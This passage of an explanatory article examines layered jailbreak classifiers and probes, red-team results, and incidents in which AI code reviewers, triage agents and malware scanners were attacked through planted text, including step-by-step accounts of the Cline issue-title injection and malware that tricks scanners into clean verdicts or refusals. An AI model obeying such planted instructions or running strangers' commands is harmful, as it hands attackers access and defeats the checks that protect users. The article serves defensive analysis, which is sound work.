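The original output classifier judged Claude's answer without seeing the question, so it could interpret the answer differently from the user, much as a mail gateway and a mail program can interpret the same email differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws but used 50% more compute.

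To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper check in front of it. While Claude writes, it calculates a long list of internal numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of internal numbers, w the list of learned weights and b a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a probability of harm. The system averages the probe's results over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual word does not stop an answer. A probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

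The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a language-model classifier. The system then combines the two scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a first check that took little computation rejected most of the candidates.

The combination also detects more than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two language-model classifiers. The 2025 theorem about filters that use less compute than the model they guard does not rule out an effective probe, because a probe uses the model's internal activations.

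Anthropic paid testers to attack all four designs. A serious flaw here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Test prompts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
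| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few flaws. At the oldest design's rate of flaws per prompt, they would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, they would still have found one flaw or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design without finding a universal jailbreak.

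The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, its rate was only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the difference. These rates count all refusals, including any that were justified.

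Even a long test by paid participants can miss a universal jailbreak. The testers found none in the third design, but experts outside the programme found at least one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more independent, though it does not name the systems it compares. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find one in the first system, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new method for another system released six months later. AISI attributes such progress to several layers of protection, including safety training, monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known weaknesses.

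The protection covers only the subjects a developer has worked on. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant. AISI warns that more capable models may even be easier to attack if they understand a language or code that the monitoring model does not.

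More generally, testers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection usually get past it eventually.

### Whether a model can be a security boundary

David C argues that a system's safety should not depend on a model's judgement. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can always trick into using its powers on their behalf. He says developers should therefore use ordinary code to limit what the model can do, instead of relying on a filter to keep malicious text away from it. He points to designs of this kind by Debenedetti and colleagues and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. He also recommends that, while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant could then not make payments while reading emails from strangers, whatever the emails said.

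Anthropic says that some universal jailbreaks may get past its layered classifiers, but that finding them takes far more effort, and it recommends using other defences as well. A company can also retrain the classifiers when a new attack appears and watch for users who repeatedly trigger them. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may be noticed before succeeding.

The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. Ordinary code can stop an email assistant from making a payment, because a payment is a specific action. It cannot reliably tell a dangerous explanation of chemistry from a harmless one, and once the user has read the answer, there is no later action to block. The realistic alternatives to a learned classifier here are refusing the whole subject or relying on the model's own training, which blocked only 14% of the jailbreaks in Anthropic's test.

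The protection this extra effort provides depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work will deter most casual users, but it is less than the twelve hours that Davidson and sylvie spent on a single firewall bypass for Vercel's bounty. A well-funded group could spend months. Anthropic seems to want stronger filters for its next models. In late November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) says the pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

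A mail scanner can use both approaches. Suppose its language model can only return a score from 0 to 100 and has no access to the network, the mailbox or any other tool. A successful prompt injection could lower a malicious email's score and let it through, but it could not make the scanner forward the company's mail to the attacker. David C's rule limits the damage of a successful injection, and a better classifier gives fewer malicious emails a low score.

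## Incidents: language-model scanners attacked through what they read

The language-model tools that outsiders have broken into so far could do much more than return a score. One ran other programs on the code it was reviewing, and another could run any command on its machine. A mail scanner that can only return a score gives an attacker little to take over. Attackers have also planted text in malware to change or prevent a model's verdict, but there is little evidence of how often this works on scanners in use.

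### CodeRabbit, January 2025

CodeRabbit reviews changes to software. When a programmer proposes a change on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, CodeRabbit gives the changed files to a language model and posts the model's review as a comment. It also runs dozens of conventional analysis tools on the files, including RuboCop, which checks Ruby programs.

RuboCop reads its settings from a file in the project it is checking, and those settings can name extra Ruby code for it to load. Whoever submits the project can therefore choose code that RuboCop will run. Amiet (2025), in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, explains how researchers at the company Kudelski Security used this:

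1. Amiet signed up for a free trial and gave CodeRabbit access to a new private repository, a folder of code on GitHub.
2. Amiet proposed a change containing a settings file, the extra code that it named, and a Ruby file long enough to make CodeRabbit start RuboCop.
3. RuboCop loaded the extra code and ran it on CodeRabbit's production server.
4. The code sent the server's environment variables, which are values that a program receives when it starts, to a machine that the researchers controlled.

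These values included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database password, and the private key that CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. CodeRabbit's customers had given it permission to read and change their code, so anyone with that key could do the same, even in private repositories. An attacker could have replaced a customer's published software with malware. The researchers tried the key on only a couple of customers' installations.

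The article's title mentions write access to a million repositories. That number comes from CodeRabbit's website and, as Amiet notes, probably includes repositories on other platforms, where the GitHub key would not work. The number of GitHub installations is firmer. Customers had installed CodeRabbit there more than 80,000 times, each time for at least one repository.

While the attack was running, CodeRabbit posted a review warning of a critical security risk in the submitted code. The review was only a comment for a programmer to read and did not affect whether RuboCop ran, so a better language model would not have prevented the attack. Barracuda's gateway had failed in much the same way when it ran a command hidden in a file name.

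CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company normally ran such tools in a sandbox but had left RuboCop outside it by mistake. CodeRabbit switched RuboCop off within an hour of the report on 24 January, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. The company found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

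Amiet thinks it is probably impossible to stop dozens of changing tools from ever running submitted code. The better course is to assume that they will, run them in isolation without secrets, and restrict their network access. Some other vendors never replied to the researchers, and their products were still vulnerable in August 2025. Qodo, which also sells an AI code reviewer, reports in *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* that researchers found a flaw that could have let outsiders run code there too. Qodo has fixed the flaw and found no sign of attacks.

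### An issue title that led to Cline's publishing tokens

The model did play a part in the next case, which involved Cline, an open-source programming assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a Claude model on GitHub to sort incoming "issues", the bug reports and requests that users post there. A triage tool like this is also a scanner because it assesses what strangers send before a person reads it, though its main purpose is to save time. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the model could run any command on the temporary machine where it worked.

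Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, traces how an attacker could get from an issue's title to the tokens, or digital keys, that Cline used to publish its software:

1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title looks like an error message and tells the reader to install a helper package first.
2. Cline's software pastes the title into the model's prompt, and the model runs the installation command.
3. The package contains a script that starts automatically during installation, so the attacker's code runs before the model can inspect it.
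4. This code has few permissions of its own, but it can write to a cache, a store of files that all of the project's automatic jobs share. It fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the older files, and puts altered files in their place.
5. At about two in the morning, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs inside that job and copies its publishing tokens.
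6. The tokens for the test versions also work for the ordinary versions, so the attacker can send an update to Cline's users.

Khan tested the first three steps on a copy of the project, and the model ran the attacker's command every time. Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no answer to that report or to several later messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the triage tool within half an hour.

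Somebody else had already tried the attack by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of GitHub activity and found that the now-deleted account glthub-actions had opened an issue with such a title on 28 January. Whoever opened the issue had apparently copied the method from Khan's tests, which were public on GitHub.

On 17 February someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the token still worked because the company had deleted the wrong one eight days earlier. The new version, which was available for about eight hours, also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without users asking for it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that the program had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours at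 an even rate.

The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is not malicious. Bargury objects that the breach was as serious as a breach can be. The rating makes sense for people who had installed that version, since they only needed to update and remove OpenClaw. It is a poor measure of the attack's danger, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

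The triage tool is by far the most likely way the intruder got in. Khan found failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that fit a tampered cache, and they came just after the issue that Bargury found. The route is still not certain. Khan calls it the most obvious one but leaves the question open, and the AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly". Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter, because the update did no damage and the same account had attacked a test project in which the company New Relic invited such attempts.

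The attack depended on the model following a stranger's instructions, but that mistake would have mattered little under stricter settings. Khan recommended letting the model only read files and use a few GitHub commands. A misleading title could then have led the model to mislabel an issue, but not to install anything. His recommendation follows David C's rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading, since a stranger had no right to run commands on Cline's machines.

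### Malware that asks for a clean verdict

The earliest documented malware with text written for AI models that analyze code is Skynet, which someone uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as unfinished, perhaps only an experiment. Its text tells the model to forget its instructions and report that it found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither did what the text said.

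Later in 2025 Koi Security found a similar sentence in a package on npm, a site where developers download ready-made code. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code but only stole passwords and keys. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of the sentence. The company does not know whether the sentence ever fooled another scanner.

The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads of the package. Neglect is enough to explain the downloads, so they are not evidence that the sentence worked. A security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package online and vulnerability databases did not flag the later versions.

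Criminals have tried the same thing on systems that review advertisements. In December 2025 the security team Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military" glasses, with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI ad review in a heading, but the text below says the team knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use.

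Cloudflare measured the effect of such text more thoroughly. In March 2026 it found scripts on its own platform that contained thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was safe. Comments are notes to human readers, which a computer skips when it runs the code. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts that they already knew to be malicious or abusive, and had seven language models judge them in 18,400 requests:

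| Scripts | Average share detected |
|---|---|
| Without added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |

A few reassuring comments therefore seemed to help the attacker's script avoid detection, while a great many made it easier to detect. The effect also depended on the model. With 20 comments, the detection rate of one cheap model fell from 90% to 67%, whereas small numbers of comments had little effect on one of the most advanced models.

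Part of the drop in the second row may have nothing to do with the comments. Files in which comments make up less than 1% tend to be large, and the models did badly on large files. With or without comments, they caught nearly all the scripts under 500 KB but only 12–18% of those over 3 MB. In one group of files of similar size, adding 20 comments even raised detection by 4.9 percentage points. Burying a few malicious lines in a large, harmless library hid them far better than any reassuring comments did. Sylvie and Davidson had also used padding to get past Cloudflare's firewall, but that firewall stopped reading, while some of the models missed malicious code they had been given in full.

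Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads a script. This would have worked on the scripts Cloudflare found, but not on the npm package, whose sentence was a value in the program rather than a comment. Removing comments also requires a parser, and an attacker might hide malicious code in something the parser mistakes for a comment, as can happen with a web application firewall.

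### Malware that tries to make the model stop

In 2026, attackers more often planted text to keep a scanner from reaching a verdict. In a campaign called Hades, they published malicious packages on PyPI on 8 June, according to Zscaler's timeline. The campaign used a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. Endor Labs found that the main script, which was over 5 MB, began with 99 lines of comments imitating a classified briefing and a jailbreak.

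The comments have no effect on the malware. They are there because a model may refuse to discuss what looks like secret weapons material. If the model refuses because of the comments at the top of the file, the scanner gets no analysis of the malicious code below them.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested this on a Shai-Hulud sample of the same type, using several models in the ways that people normally use them:

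| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every set-up tested | refused |
| Gemini, through its programming interface | refused |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | detected the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | detected the malware |

Cohen attributes the refusals to safety filters around the models. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The test shows that planted text can stop a current model from delivering a correct analysis, but it used a single file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

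A refusal is a loss of availability for the scanner, as when an archive makes an antivirus engine run out of time. It lets malware evade detection only if the scanner fails open, treating the refusal as a clean result. Cohen recommends sending files that trigger a refusal to another kind of analysis or to a person, and treating text aimed at an AI analyst as itself a sign of malware. Conventional methods are unaffected, as an analysis in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) also points out.

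Companies that make models face a trade-off. A more sensitive filter stops more people who want help with weapons, but also makes it easier for malware authors to trigger a refusal. Neither Cohen nor anyone else cited here has measured how the two effects compare.

A third method is to make the model believe that its own tools have failed. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data, which SentinelLABS links with high confidence to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, full disks, lack of memory and similar problems. They imitate the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file, so the model may take them for real errors and give up. SentinelLABS describes this purpose but reports no test of whether the messages achieve it. No conventional engine on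 VirusTotal detected the program at the time, but the fake messages cannot explain that.

### Parsers in the software that runs the model

Attackers can plant text that changes what the model writes. They can also use a file to attack the serving software that runs the model. This software receives requests, converts their contents into numbers and passes the numbers to the model. Researchers have found memory corruption in vLLM, a widely used open-source example.

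The first of two serious flaws, CVE-2025-62164, became public in November 2025. Users could send vLLM prompts already converted into numbers, including in a compact format that lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions. When vLLM expanded the list, it did not check that every position lay within the memory it had reserved. A false position could make it write outside that memory, which could crash the server and might let the sender run code. This is nearly the same mistake as the unchecked size field in Symantec's unpacking routine.

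The second flaw, CVE-2026-22778, followed in February 2026. A sender could submit an invalid picture and receive an error message that revealed a memory address, which greatly weakened the protection from ASLR. The sender could then submit a video that exploited a flaw in a JPEG 2000 decoder. That flaw came from an outside library, as did many of the flaws in Symantec's engine and one in Barracuda's gateway.

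These flaws affect only some of the language-model scanners that run on vLLM. The sender of an email cannot exploit the first flaw against a mail scanner that builds its own prompts from plain text, because the sender has no way to submit a prompt in numbers. The second flaw is a greater concern for a scanner that checks videos uploaded to a website, because it has to decode whatever strangers send. The model's training makes no difference in either case, because the damage occurs before the model processes any input.

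### What these reports can support

The cases differ in who carried out the attack and in whether it worked:

| Case | Attacker | Failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, January 2025 | researchers | takeover | worked, through RuboCop |
| Skynet, June 2025 | unknown author | attempted evasion | failed on two models |
| npm package, late 2025 | criminals | attempted evasion | unknown |
| Scam advertisement, December 2025 | criminals | attempted evasion | no confirmed success |
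| vLLM, November 2025 and February 2026 | researchers | takeover or crash | flaws fixed |
| Cline, January and February 2026 | unknown, probably a bug hunter | takeover, by misusing the model's access to commands | very probably worked |
| Scripts on Cloudflare, March 2026 | users of the platform | attempted evasion | Cloudflare noticed them; similar text fooled some models in tests |
| Hades and Shai-Hulud, June 2026 | criminals | loss of availability, or evasion if the scanner fails open | stopped some models in a test |
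| macOS.Gaslight, June 2026 | group linked to North Korea | attempted loss of availability | no published test |

In two of these cases, outsiders took over, or very probably took over, a language-model tool in real use. The researchers who broke into CodeRabbit reported the flaw to the company, while the intruder at Cline published an unauthorised version of its program. There are no confirmed reports of planted text getting malware past a scanner that a company was relying on. This offers limited reassurance, because security companies can report only the text they notice. If planted text causes a scanner to classify a malicious package as safe, there may be nothing to report, so failed attacks are probably overrepresented among the known examples.

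The companies that publish these reports also have a reason to make the threat look large, since many of them sell protection against it. Their detailed findings are often more careful than their headlines, as with Unit 42's ad review, but summaries of those findings can be careless. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) describes the fake messages as causing tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis, an effect SentinelLABS never reported. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would include an attack that nobody has shown to have succeeded.

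Academic measurements are still scarce. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) examined instructions for AI systems on ordinary websites. It found that smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and less often when the page's structure was kept. The figure does not apply to malware scanners, which have different instructions and read different material. But an attacker can easily publish hundreds of packages, so even a much lower success rate could be useful to them.

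None of these reports gives the number of language-model scanners in use or the number of files they check, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Companies that run such scanners could help by publishing how many scans end in a refusal or an unreadable reply, and what happens to those files next. Cloudflare got both refusals and malformed replies in its experiment when it added a thousand or more comments, but it left the malformed replies out of its detection rates by comment share.
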